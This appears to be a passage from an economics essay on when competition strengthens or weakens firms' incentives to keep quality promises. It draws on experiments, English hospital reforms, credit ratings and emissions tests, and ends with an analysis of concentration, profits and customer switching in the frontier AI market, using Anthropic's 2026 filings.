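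A seller always earned 25 points more by delivering low quality instead of high. At a price of 55, a high-quality product gave the buyer 30 points and the seller 25, while a low-quality one gave the buyer 5 and the seller 50. Buyers who did not trust the seller took a plain item of known quality instead, which gave them 20 points and the seller 15. A seller with no visitors earned nothing.

| | Monopoly, free price | Monopoly, fixed price | Four sellers, free prices | Four sellers, fixed price |
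|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price asked | 59.60 | 55 | 47.06 | 55 |
| Buyers who trusted the seller | 36% | 51% | 85% | 90% |
| Share of these purchases that were good | 60% | 73% | 80% | 94% |
| Periods of lost trust that would cancel the gain from cheating | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The last row is calculated from the payoffs, assuming that every buyer stops trusting a seller that cheats. At the fixed price, a distrusted monopolist earns 15 points from each buyer instead of 25. It loses 10 points a period, so it takes two and a half periods to lose the 25 points it gained by cheating. When buyers can leave, a distrusted seller loses all 25 points in one period. The figures for free prices use the average prices buyers paid, which were 54.18 under monopoly and 42.85 with four sellers. The gain from cheating is the same in all four markets, so they differ only in how much a seller loses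 when buyers stop trusting it, and quality is higher where that loss is larger.

Choice had a large effect on quality at both free and fixed prices. The evidence that fixing prices improves quality and trust is weaker. With four sellers, fixing prices led to a statistically significant improvement in quality, but the increase in trust was not significant. In the monopolies, 77 percent of purchases in the second half of the experiment were of good quality with free prices, compared with 78 percent with fixed prices.

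Sellers behaved well until the last period or two, when quality fell sharply. This suggests they were protecting future business, since gratitude would have lasted to the end. But if everyone had reasoned the way Klein and Leffler assume in their argument about a known closing date, sellers would have cheated from the start.

When four sellers could set their own prices, buyers chose the cheapest one 85 percent of the time and the one with the best record only 58 percent of the time. Sellers who delivered good quality charged an average of 42.42 points, slightly less than the 44.35 charged by those who cheated. Buyers had less reason to be careful as prices fell. Compared with the plain item, a bad product left them 15 points worse off at a price of 55, 5 points worse off at 45, and no worse off at the minimum price of 40. In the second half, buyers paid an average of 40.76, close to that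 minimum.

Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2016) conclude in the published version of *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods* that buyers who have to compare sellers on both price and reputation tend to focus on price. In a 2015 version, they also report that buyers focus less on quality, and get less of it, when the experimenters fix the price too low. This suggests that a fixed price helps only if it leaves sellers a reasonable margin.

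These results support Kranton's view that buyers will take a low price and that price competition can eliminate the premium for honesty. But quality was still higher than in the monopolies, because sellers risked losing their customers altogether. Quality might have fallen further if sellers had been free to charge less than 40 points, or if they had not earned a safe 15 points on each plain item.

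As in the umbrella example with colluding firms, higher quality did not make buyers better off. With four sellers, buyers earned an average of 1,058 points over the whole experiment when prices were free and 831 when they were fixed. Sellers' average earnings were higher under fixed prices, at 758 points compared with 504.

### Two reforms of English hospitals

England's National Health Service has tried both kinds of competition, and patients do not pay for hospital care under either. Under a reform that began in 1991, hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities, which bought care for the people in their area. Prices were negotiable, and the authorities had very little information about quality. Under a second reform, which took full effect in 2006, the government set a price for almost every treatment and patients chose their hospital.

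Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality* (2008), studied the first reform by comparing death rates among heart-attack patients. Researchers often use this measure because such deaths are fairly common and hard for hospitals to hide (Mordoh 2011). Propper and colleagues counted the rivals within a 30-minute drive of each hospital and followed death rates from 1991 to 1999. Areas with many hospitals may differ from others in many ways, but the government also changed its policy over these years, encouraging competition until 1995, playing it down in 1996 and 1997, and discouraging it afterwards.

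Hospitals in more competitive areas had higher death rates, and the gap was largest around 1995, when competition was strongest. In a 2003 working paper, Propper and colleagues estimated that the extra deaths associated with competition outnumbered the lives saved by better technology over the whole period. But competition shortened waiting times, which the health authorities buying the care could easily observe. Hospitals seem to have competed on price and waiting times while neglecting the parts of quality that these buyers could not see.

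The second reform required family doctors to offer each patient a choice of five hospitals from January 2006. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011), in *Death by Market Power*, compared about 160 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. The reform applied to all of them, but it put more pressure on those with many rivals nearby. They estimated

D_it = β_0 + β_1 A_t + β_2 A_t H_it + β_3 H_it + β_4 X_it + μ_i + ε_it,

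where D_it is the death rate at hospital i in year t and A_t is 1 after the reform and 0 before it. H_it is the HHI in the area the hospital serves, and X_it stands for other factors such as patients' ages. The term μ_i covers lasting differences between hospitals, such as being in a city, and ε_it is chance. The important number is β_2, which measures how much the relationship between concentration and deaths changed after the reform.

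A good hospital may attract patients from far away, which can make its market look more concentrated. Gaynor and colleagues therefore used factors such as distance, age and severity of illness to predict where patients would go, and calculated the HHI from these predictions.

Deaths and concentration are both in logarithms, so β_2 gives the percentage change in deaths for each 1 percent change in the HHI, which was 0.246 for heart-attack patients. After the reform, a hospital in a market with a 10 percent higher HHI therefore had a heart-attack death rate about 2.5 percent higher than the earlier pattern would predict, or a third of a percentage point on an average of 13.2 percent. For deaths from all causes, the same difference in concentration raised the rate by about 0.7 percent. Heart-attack deaths were more common in the less concentrated markets in 2003, but less common there by 2007.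 Competition did not raise spending, and patients' stays became shorter.

Gaynor and colleagues found no effect when they repeated the calculation for 2001 and 2003, before the main reforms. This makes it less likely that results at hospitals facing more and less competition were already diverging. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) reports that the published version of the study found heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) also found that heart-attack deaths fell faster in competitive areas after the reform.

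The two reforms fit the idea that competition improves quality when prices are fixed and may damage it when they are not. In the 1990s, however, a health authority chose the hospital with little information about quality, while after 2006 patients and their doctors chose, and from 2007 a public website gave them figures on death and infection rates. These changes made a hospital more likely to lose patients over poor care, even apart from the change in pricing. Information may also explain why competition with free prices lowered quality in hospitals but raised it in Huck and colleagues' laboratory experiment, where buyers could see every seller's full record.

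The King's Fund's *Understanding New Labour's market reforms* (2011) points out that other policies and a large increase in funding make the second reform hard to evaluate. More money for every hospital could not by itself explain why competitive areas improved more, but it could if hospitals there received more of it or used it better. Bevan and Skellern reviewed the research on both reforms and questioned whether it justified the government's plans to extend competition.

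American studies also disagree, even though Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals fixed prices. Kessler and McClellan found more heart-attack deaths in concentrated markets, according to Gaynor and colleagues. Gowrisankaran and Town found the opposite in Los Angeles, and Mukamel and colleagues found no relationship between concentration and deaths from all causes.

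It is also unclear how much of the English improvement came from hospitals protecting their reputations. Ambulances take heart-attack patients to the nearest hospital, so a hospital does not directly gain such patients by saving more of them. Gaynor and colleagues treat these deaths as a sign of how well the whole hospital works, reasoning that a hospital that improves its general standards to attract patients for planned operations will also save more emergency patients. Patients did respond to quality, since the hospitals with the lowest heart-attack death rates in 2003 had larger increases in planned admissions by 2007. But in a government survey, only 45 percent of patients remembered being offered a choice.

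Competition may also have changed how hospitals were run. The American Economic Association describes a 2015 study which found that English hospitals facing more competition were better managed. It also describes interviews in which staff said they wanted their hospital to be known as the best for particular procedures. Managers may have made improvements because they feared losing patients, but professional pride could have had the same effect without any financial threat.

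Heart-attack deaths can also be a misleading measure of overall hospital quality. Propper and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals in the 1990s might have neglected emergency care, where patients had no choice, to improve planned care, where buyers could go elsewhere. If so, competition could have raised overall quality even though more heart-attack patients died.

### Late flights

Airlines set their own fares, and passengers know when a flight is late. In a 2003 study of American airlines, Michael Mazzeo found that delays were more common and longer on routes where only one airline flew direct. This is consistent with airlines taking more care when passengers can switch. But routes with one airline may differ from others in ways that also affect delays.

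Jeffrey Prince and Daniel Simon (2015) instead studied how established airlines responded to Southwest, a low-cost airline with a good punctuality record. When Southwest entered a route, or seemed likely to, the airlines already flying there became less punctual. Prince and Simon suggest that these airlines may have cut costs to compete on price, which would fit the laboratory results. Alternatively, they may have left punctuality to Southwest and tried to appeal to passengers who cared more about something else. An airline that did this would be offering a different product and might not be breaking any promise.

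### When buyers cannot see the cheating

Deaths and delays are easier to observe than most other failures to deliver the promised quality. Mimra and colleagues studied a credence good, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, in an experiment with 320 participants in Cologne. In each market, four customers each had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or major, and only an expert could tell which. A minor treatment cost the expert 2 and cured only minor problems, while a major treatment cost 6 and cured both kinds. A cure was worth 10 to the customer.

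An expert could cheat by undertreating, which means giving the minor treatment for a major problem, but the customer would notice that the problem remained. An expert could also overcharge by giving the minor treatment and billing for the major one, which a cured customer could not detect. Each market had four experts, so the experiment tested price competition and did not compare monopoly with competition.

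In some markets the experts set their own prices. In others, the experimenters fixed prices for the first nine rounds, at 4 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one. Some customers could see only their own past dealings with each expert, while others could see everyone's. The table shows how often experts cheated in the first nine rounds when they had the opportunity.

| | Customers see only their own history | Customers see everyone's history |
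|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment, fixed prices | 31% | 24% |
| Undertreatment, free prices | 58% | 63% |
| Overcharging, fixed prices | 71% | 41% |
| Overcharging, free prices | 78% | 87% |

Undertreatment was about twice as common when experts competed on price as when prices were fixed. Experts who had undertreated someone cut their average price for the major treatment from 7.30 to 6.04, which left almost no profit for an expert who provided it properly. Customers also went back to them more often than under fixed prices, and this kind of forgiveness weakens the incentive in Hörner's model. Dulleck and colleagues had earlier run the same experiment with free prices and found that having a reputation made almost no difference. Experts undertreated 61 percent of the time when customers could not tell them apart and 59 percent when they could.

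When experts set their own prices, giving customers more information did not reduce undertreatment, and there is weak evidence that overcharging increased. Mimra and colleagues think that customers who could see what everyone else paid put more pressure on prices, which made honest work less profitable. With fixed prices, overcharging was less common when customers could see everyone's history. They could then notice an expert who billed nearly everybody for the major treatment, though only about half should have needed it.

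The payoffs suggest why overcharging was so common. At the fixed prices, a completely honest expert earned 2 from each customer and an expert with no customers received 1.6, so a reputation for complete honesty was worth very little. An expert who cured everyone but always billed for the major treatment earned an average of 4 per customer. Overcharging therefore provided much of the profit that gave experts a reason to cure their customers.

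Mimra and colleagues also ran some markets with fixed prices of 3 and 7, where honest work earned only 1 per customer. Experts in these markets overcharged about 70 percent of the time, even when customers could see everyone's history. Undertreatment was about as common as with the higher fixed prices. Experts therefore gave up some profit to avoid undertreatment, which customers would notice, but not to avoid overcharging, which experts could hide.

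In the last seven rounds, the experimenters lowered the fixed price of the major treatment to 3, half of what it cost the expert, and undertreatment rose to 87 percent. The low price may not have been the main reason, because the game was nearly over and undertreatment also rose to 78 percent in the markets with free prices.

A field experiment by Schneider (2012), which Mimra and colleagues describe, tested whether the prospect of repeat business changes how garages treat customers. Schneider took a car with known defects to be repaired. He gave some garages a nearby home address and said he was looking for a regular mechanic, and he told others that he was about to move away. Many garages did unnecessary repairs or failed to do necessary ones, and he found no evidence that the prospect of a regular customer made them more honest.

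## What competition does when buyers prefer a lax supplier

Hospital patients and airline passengers want good work, but the owner of an old car may want a lenient emissions test even though the testing station has promised an honest one. An honest test protects people who breathe the exhaust but could cost the owner hundreds of dollars in repairs. If the owner leaves a strict station for a lenient one, the strict station loses business because it kept its promise.

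### How a kept promise can lose customers

In the basic condition, G ≤ d × δ × (V_G − V_B), customers leave only if the firm cheats. Suppose instead that some customers leave because the firm is honest, and write L for the future profit it loses with them. The firm then keeps its promise only if

G + δ × L ≤ d × δ × (V_G − V_B).

Here V_G − V_B is what the firm would lose if the authorities or the people the promise protects found out that it had cheated. Its customers may already know about the cheating and not mind.

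For example, a garage might have 1,000 regular customers who each bring in $100 a year in profit from repairs. It also tests their cars for the state, and 70 of them should fail this year. With δ at 0.9, keeping a customer from next year onwards is worth $1,000 at that point. If there is a lenient garage across the road and half the owners whose cars fail move there for good, the first garage loses 35 customers by testing honestly, so L is $35,000. If the state catches it passing dirty cars, it loses its licence and all its customers, who are worth $1 million. If a false pass takes as much work as an honest test, G is zero, and the garage will test honestly only if cheating carries at least a 3.5 percent chance of losing its licence. With no rival nearby, L is zero and even a tiny risk is enough.

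L depends on what rival garages do. If every garage in town is strict, a car owner gains nothing by leaving. But each additional garage makes it more likely that at least one is lenient, and the others must then match it or lose customers. Customers' threat to leave is as strong as in Hörner's model, but here they reward a reputation for leniency. The same could happen with AI developers' safety promises that protect outsiders more than customers.

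Customers do not always prefer the lax firm. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes research which found that companies' sales suffered after misconduct, but that the effect was significant only where they faced competition. Companies under competitive pressure also tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. In Thanassoulis's (2022) model, markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response, or if firms react to new rivals by specialising in a niche. Competition encourages leniency only when enough customers want it and are willing to act on that preference.

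### Credit ratings that the borrower pays for

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually pays a credit rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay them. Ratings run from AAA, the safest, down through steps called notches. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are "investment grade" and the rest are "speculative grade". Investors can see the ratings for free and want them to be accurate, but the borrower wants a high rating because that lowers its interest payments. Agencies charged investors instead until the early 1970s, around the time that cheap photocopying made it easy to pass ratings on to people who hadn't paid.

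For decades two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated the credit rating business. A third, Fitch, then grew through mergers and acquisitions, and its share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used this growth to study how competition affected the two older agencies. They measured competition by Fitch's share of bond ratings in each industry and year from 1995 to 2006. Between the first and second halves of this period, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, for example, but only from 12 to 15 percent in air, water and road transport. By comparing industries, they could account for lasting differences between them and for changes that affected all of them at once.

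Where Fitch gained market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) was associated with a rise in ratings equivalent to one extra notch for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and accounted for changes in their finances, the figure was about one in nine. Ratings rose more for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

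Investors could in principle adjust for generous ratings, but the ratings also became less informative. Investors should demand a higher return, or yield, for holding a bond with a worse rating. This relationship weakened by about a third as competition rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

Ratings also became worse at predicting default. Speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years when Fitch had 13 percent of ratings, but only 2.2 times as likely when it had 31 percent. These ratios are imprecise because they come from fewer than 200 defaults, but the two other measures show the same pattern.

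Becker and Milbourn explain their results with Klein and Leffler's argument that competition leaves firms with less future profit to protect. The agencies' fear of losing borrowers to a more generous rival could have the same effect. The larger increase for indebted companies fits the second explanation, since those companies had the most reason to press for better ratings. Under either explanation, poor ratings take a long time to come to light, because agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before the money is due.

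The finding would be misleading if Fitch had grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising anyway or where defaults were hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch had grown faster in industries with more borrowing or higher profits, and companies' accounts predicted default equally well whatever Fitch's share. But when Bae, Kang and Wang controlled for unobserved differences between industries in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), they found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings.

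The wider evidence is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021) reports that Bae and colleagues later found a pattern in Canada similar to the one Becker and Milbourn had found. When S&P's market share there rose sharply, the smaller agency DBRS issued more favorable and less informative ratings.

Vu and colleagues examined the credit ratings of 132 national governments from 2000 to 2016. After a one-standard-deviation increase in Fitch's share of a region's ratings, S&P's ratings were about 1 notch higher and Moody's about 1.6 notches higher. The effect was stronger for ratings that governments had paid for, as we would expect if the agencies were trying to please their customers. But when DBRS, a newcomer, gained share, the larger agencies became stricter, even though DBRS's own ratings were more generous. Vu and colleagues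 suggest that the larger agencies preferred to undermine DBRS's credibility rather than match its ratings.

A borrower gains little from a rating that investors don't believe, so investors can punish a lax rating agency by ignoring its ratings, even though they don't pay its fees. Regulation weakens this punishment. Some pension funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, and insurers need less capital if their bonds have good ratings. A borrower may therefore want a high rating even from an agency that well-informed investors distrust.

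### Shopping for a good rating

Honest agencies can also mislead investors if borrowers choose which ratings to publish. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a borrower that sees an agency's rating privately and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors are sophisticated and treat a missing rating as a bad sign. Trusting investors take published ratings at face value and infer nothing from a missing one.

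Suppose each rating agency judges an investment correctly 80 percent of the time, makes its mistakes independently of the others and reports what it believes. With one agency, a bad investment has a 20 percent chance of getting a good rating. The chance of getting at least one good rating rises to 36 percent with two agencies and 49 percent with three. The borrower can publish the good rating, hide any bad ones and sell to trusting investors at too high a price. Sophisticated investors may then avoid even investments they would have bought at a fair price.

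Bolton and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, society does better with one honest rating agency than with two, even though two ratings together contain more information than one. The result requires a large enough share of trusting investors, because sophisticated investors would recognize that issuers shop for favorable ratings.

An agency in the model may also lie by giving every investment a good rating. It does this if its fee is larger than the expected loss to its reputation, which is the chance that a bad investment defaults and exposes the lie, multiplied by the future profit the agency would lose. A monopolist can charge a higher fee, because a first good rating is worth more to a borrower than a second. The higher fee increases both what it gains from lying now and the future profit it would lose if exposed.

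In a two-period version, where an agency that loses its reputation loses the next period's fees, the size of the fee cancels out of the decision to lie, just as the number of customers did for the umbrella makers. If a bad investment defaults half the time, any agency will lie unless the next period's profit matters to it more than twice as much as this period's. A monopoly and a duopoly are therefore equally honest. If, for some other reason, the monopolist lied and the two competitors did not, the duopoly would be better.

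In *Credit Rating and Competition*, Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010) present a model in which agencies inflate ratings more when they compete than when one has a monopoly. But Vu and colleagues also describe a laboratory experiment by Rabanal and Rud (2018) in which competition made it less tempting to inflate ratings. Competition lowered the fees agencies could charge, and fewer buyers were naive.

Ratings shopping is unlikely to explain Becker and Milbourn's results for corporate bonds. S&P and Moody's rate almost all the bonds that companies sell to the public in the United States, whether or not the company pays, so a company cannot hide their ratings. Shopping is easier with complex products such as bundles of mortgages, because agencies cannot rate them without information from the seller.

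### Emissions tests in New York

Customers value a pass certificate from an emissions testing station because the state accepts it, even if nobody believes the test was honest. They therefore have no reason to avoid a station known to be lenient, unless the state finds out.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied all 28 million computer-based tests of cars and light vehicles at 11,423 licensed stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price. Most stations were repair shops, dealers or petrol stations, which could earn more from a customer's other business than from the test. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost over $2,200 a year, and a garage would typically keep about half of that after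 direct costs.

Bennett and colleagues measured competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. The average was 1.6. After they allowed for each car's model, age and mileage, the area and the year, each additional neighbor raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. About 7 percent of cars failed, so each neighbor turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival had about three times this effect, and pass rates kept rising until a station had about six. The estimate implies that at least 39,000 more tests over the four years would have ended in failure if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles.

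Higher pass rates are not direct evidence of fraud, but three comparisons make it the most likely explanation.

The first uses stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. This makes it less likely that stations in crowded areas had learned better techniques from one another.

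The second comparison uses a stricter rule for cars built from 2001 onwards. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but this also resets the indicators that show whether the computer has finished checking the engine. Cars built from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two of these indicators unset, while newer cars could have only one, which made it harder to pass a car by erasing its codes. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

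The third comparison uses luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations when others were nearby. Competition had no significant effect on these cars' pass rates.

A failed test made an owner 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the following year, and stations with more competitors were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The figures do not show how many of these owners left to find a lenient station, since some may have been annoyed or thought the test was wrong.

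Each nearby rival raised new stations' pass rates by about 0.29 percentage points, four times the effect on established stations. Without rivals, new stations were stricter than established ones. New businesses often attract customers with low prices, as in Shapiro's model, but these stations could not change the price of a test and seem to have offered leniency instead.

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that competition caused the leniency, because stations choose where to open. A monopoly might also have a lower pass rate because it fails sound cars to sell unnecessary repairs to customers who have nowhere else to go. But we would expect this to affect newer cars too, and competition made no difference to their pass rates.

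### What makes a supplier strict

A firm with no rivals has no customers to win by being lenient, but that does not give it a reason to be strict. If nobody will ever find out whether it cheated, d is zero, and the firm will cheat whenever that saves it anything. In New York, 10.9 percent of stations that never had a neighbor within 0.2 miles were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1 percent of the others. Stations without a neighbor were almost as likely as the rest to be among the most lenient tenth (9.6 percent compared with 10.4 percent). Having a neighbor therefore explained little of the variation in strictness.

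The tighter rule for newer cars removed the effect of competition in New York without reducing the number of stations. Audits can also help by raising d, the chance that a dishonest garage loses its licence. In 2010, New York's motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, which, together with consumer complaints, led it to revoke 66 testing licences and suspend 109. In the garage example, competition raised the value of d needed to keep a garage honest from almost zero to 3.5 percent, and d would have to be 7 percent if all 70 owners left after failing. An authority therefore has to audit more often where customers can easily switch. Bennett and colleagues likewise suggest that regulators watch highly competitive markets more closely.

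Regulation may have had a similar effect on rating agencies. Vu and colleagues found that competition had a weaker effect on governments' ratings after Europe and the United States tightened their rules from 2010, especially for S&P and Moody's. They take this as a sign that regulators can encourage new agencies without making ratings more lenient. But the financial crisis had damaged the agencies' reputations, so they might have become more careful even under the old rules.

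The prospect of paying damages would make cheating more costly for a firm, but only if victims could show who had harmed them. An investor can name the agency that rated a bond, but a child with asthma cannot trace the illness to one garage's false emissions tests. Audits therefore suit emissions testing better than lawsuits do.

Another remedy is to change who pays. Becker and Milbourn cite Hong and Kacperczyk's finding that competition improved the work of stock analysts, who are paid indirectly by the investors who use their recommendations. Analysts also make short-term predictions, so investors learn sooner whether they were right. But competition can improve accuracy even in the rating business. Doherty and colleagues found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market where A.M. Best had been the only rating agency.

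If borrowers continue to pay for ratings, regulators can change when they pay. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies that borrowers would pay in advance, whatever the result. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, advance payment removes an agency's reason to inflate a rating, but borrowers can still hide ratings they dislike, so agencies must also publish every rating a borrower requests. An agency that has already been paid may then skimp on its analysis, so somebody still has to check its methods.

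## Concentration, profit and switching in the frontier AI market

An AI developer's customers can switch to another supplier. How much that threat matters depends on how many acceptable suppliers they have, how much profit they bring the developer and how hard it is to switch. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish detailed accounts in October 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The accounts provide some of this information for one developer.

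### Where the market begins and ends

If buyers of the most capable models would consider only five companies' products, the market is highly concentrated by American standards, whatever the companies' shares. The threshold is an HHI of 1,800. Five equal firms have an HHI of 2,000, and unequal shares would raise it. A single company with 42.5 percent of sales would also put the index above 1,800, even if it had a hundred small rivals.

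Deciding which buyers belong to the same market is harder. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, said Claude had a solid base of business users but was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". When companies lead with one kind of buyer and trail with another, a single HHI for the whole industry understates the concentration that each kind of buyer faces. Suppose three companies have 80, 10 and 10 percent of consumer sales and 10, 80 and 10 percent of business sales, and the two markets are the same size. The HHI is 6,600 in each market but 4,150 for the two combined.

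Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that other companies can run the models and sell access to them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured requests for frequently used models of this kind. The two most popular, DeepSeek-V3/R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, received 32 and 25 percent of the requests. The HHI was 2,020 with each model shown counted separately. The Chinese company DeepSeek made both of the top two, and counting them as one supplier raises the HHI to about 3,640. Combining the Qwen models, which all come from Alibaba, would raise it further.

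These figures leave out models like Claude, whose weights are secret. They also understate customers' choice in one respect, since a buyer who distrusts the company running an open-weight model can switch to another that runs the same model. Switching doesn't help if the developer neglected to test the model.

The HHI also doesn't measure the business that AI developers do with each other. Anthropic has agreed to buy about $121.3 billion of cloud computing from Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its other large suppliers include Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (Herrera and Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 makes clear it’s on the hook for billions in compute*). Google may therefore recover part of its loss when a Gemini customer moves to Claude, whereas a restaurant normally gets nothing back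 when it loses a diner to a rival. The effect of one customer is small, because Anthropic owes much of the money however heavily people use its models. In the longer run, though, Anthropic can pay Google only if its own sales keep growing.

### What customers are worth to Anthropic

The table shows Anthropic's results for 2026, based on figures Rijo took from the company's amended filing of November 2. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

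| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power bought under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this loss came from revaluing notes as the company's shares rose in value, so it is unrelated to how much Anthropic earns from its customers.

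In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Herrera and Kahn. That is a margin of 85 percent, compared with 4 percent for the honest umbrella maker. But Anthropic also spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models and about $4.9 billion on everything else, leaving an operating loss of $0.7 billion.

Which margin to use as the quality premium depends on which costs Anthropic would avoid if customers left. If it had lost customers who brought in a tenth of that revenue, it would have given up $1.63 billion and saved $0.24 billion on serving them, leaving it $1.39 billion worse off. If it could also have cut all its other costs by a tenth, it would have been slightly better off without those customers. The true loss is probably nearer $1.39 billion, because training a model costs the same however many people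 use it. A developer with an operating loss can therefore still have a lot of money to lose by disappointing its customers.

### Whether expected profit can serve as the premium

Klein and Leffler's argument depends on future profits, which need not come soon. In June, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as a $965 billion company. With δ at 0.9, a firm would need a profit of $96.5 billion every year to be worth that much, which is more than Anthropic's entire revenue even at its third-quarter rate. Investors are therefore paying almost entirely for profits they expect later.

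The prospect of distant profits can keep a firm honest, but that incentive weakens sharply once the firm begins to doubt that it will survive. In a hypothetical example, one developer earns a steady $5.5 billion a year, while another loses $1 billion a year for five years and then earns $10 billion a year. With δ at 0.9, each company's future is worth about $55 billion today. If tougher competition makes survival less certain and δ falls to 0.7, the first company is still worth $18 billion, but the second is worth less than $3 billion and so has much less reason to protect its reputation.

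A high valuation also measures only V_G, the value of the company's future with its present reputation. If a scandal reduced Anthropic's expected profits by 1 percent, its owners would lose about $10 billion, but they might lose very little if nearly all its customers stayed.

Rijo reports that Anthropic has also committed to future payments of about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A payment that Anthropic must make whether or not its customers stay reduces V_G and V_B by the same amount, so it does not change the reputation at stake. Such a payment therefore differs from the kind of bond that Klein and Leffler describe, which a firm forfeits if it cheats.

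Computing power may also be easy to resell, unlike a sign with the firm's name on it, because other AI developers can use the same chips and data centers. Anthropic reported that short-term computing power cost significantly more in 2026 than comparable power under its long-term contracts. If it could resell capacity under those contracts, it might even have made a profit on capacity it no longer needed. This would offset some of the loss from customers leaving and so weaken its incentive to keep them. Resale would offset less after a scandal that hurt the whole industry, since rivals would then need less computing power too.

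A brand name and a trained model are harder to sell once buyers distrust them, but models lose their commercial value quickly anyway. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A developer therefore has to keep spending on research to keep its customers. This spending resembles Rasmusen's example of a sign that costs money every year and leaves an honest firm no profit to protect. Frontier developers will avoid that outcome if their revenue outgrows their research costs. But if they respond to each other by spending ever more on research, they could use up the quality premium without anyone cutting prices.

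Large commitments can also weaken the incentive if the company gets into trouble. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so once the company seems likely to fail anyway, they have little to lose from a gamble, like the owners of Keeley's banks with low charter values. Anthropic doesn't look close to this point, since Mowshowitz puts its funds at $131 billion. But if it spread its commitments evenly over twenty years, they would cost about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of its annualized third-quarter revenue.

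The argument so far assumes that the people in charge care only about profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company that must also consider the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of its directors. The founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters but no right to profits. These arrangements allow the company's leaders to keep a promise that costs shareholders money, although Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

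### How easily customers can leave

Anthropic's customers can mostly leave whenever they like. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and Herrera and Kahn report that many contracts let customers use less or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months' revenue at the third-quarter rate.

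Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. It has reason to want such contracts, since it has to pay for its computing power whether or not customers use it. But customers who sign them cannot punish a broken promise by leaving until the contract ends, so the contracts weaken the threat of exit in the same way as the switching costs in Hörner's model.

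The filing also gives Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what the same customers spent a year earlier. It was about 900 percent in September 2026, so those customers as a group were spending about nine times as much. The figure shows little about how many customers left or why. It would still be 900 percent if customers accounting for a tenth of revenue had left and the rest had increased their spending tenfold.

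*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) provides more direct evidence on switching. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers can buy access to many companies' models. Fradkin found that new models gained users rapidly and that their use levelled off within weeks. Some models took most of their users from competing models, while others mainly attracted new users. Many applications used several models at once.

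An application that already uses two companies' models can shift work between them without starting from scratch, which should strengthen the exit threat. But its makers may use each model for something the other does badly. Fradkin interpreted his findings as a sign that models differ enough for their developers to keep customers and some power over prices. In Bar-Isaac's terms, the products are substitutes, but far from perfect ones. OpenRouter's customers may also be unusually willing to switch, since easy access to many models is a reason to use a marketplace.

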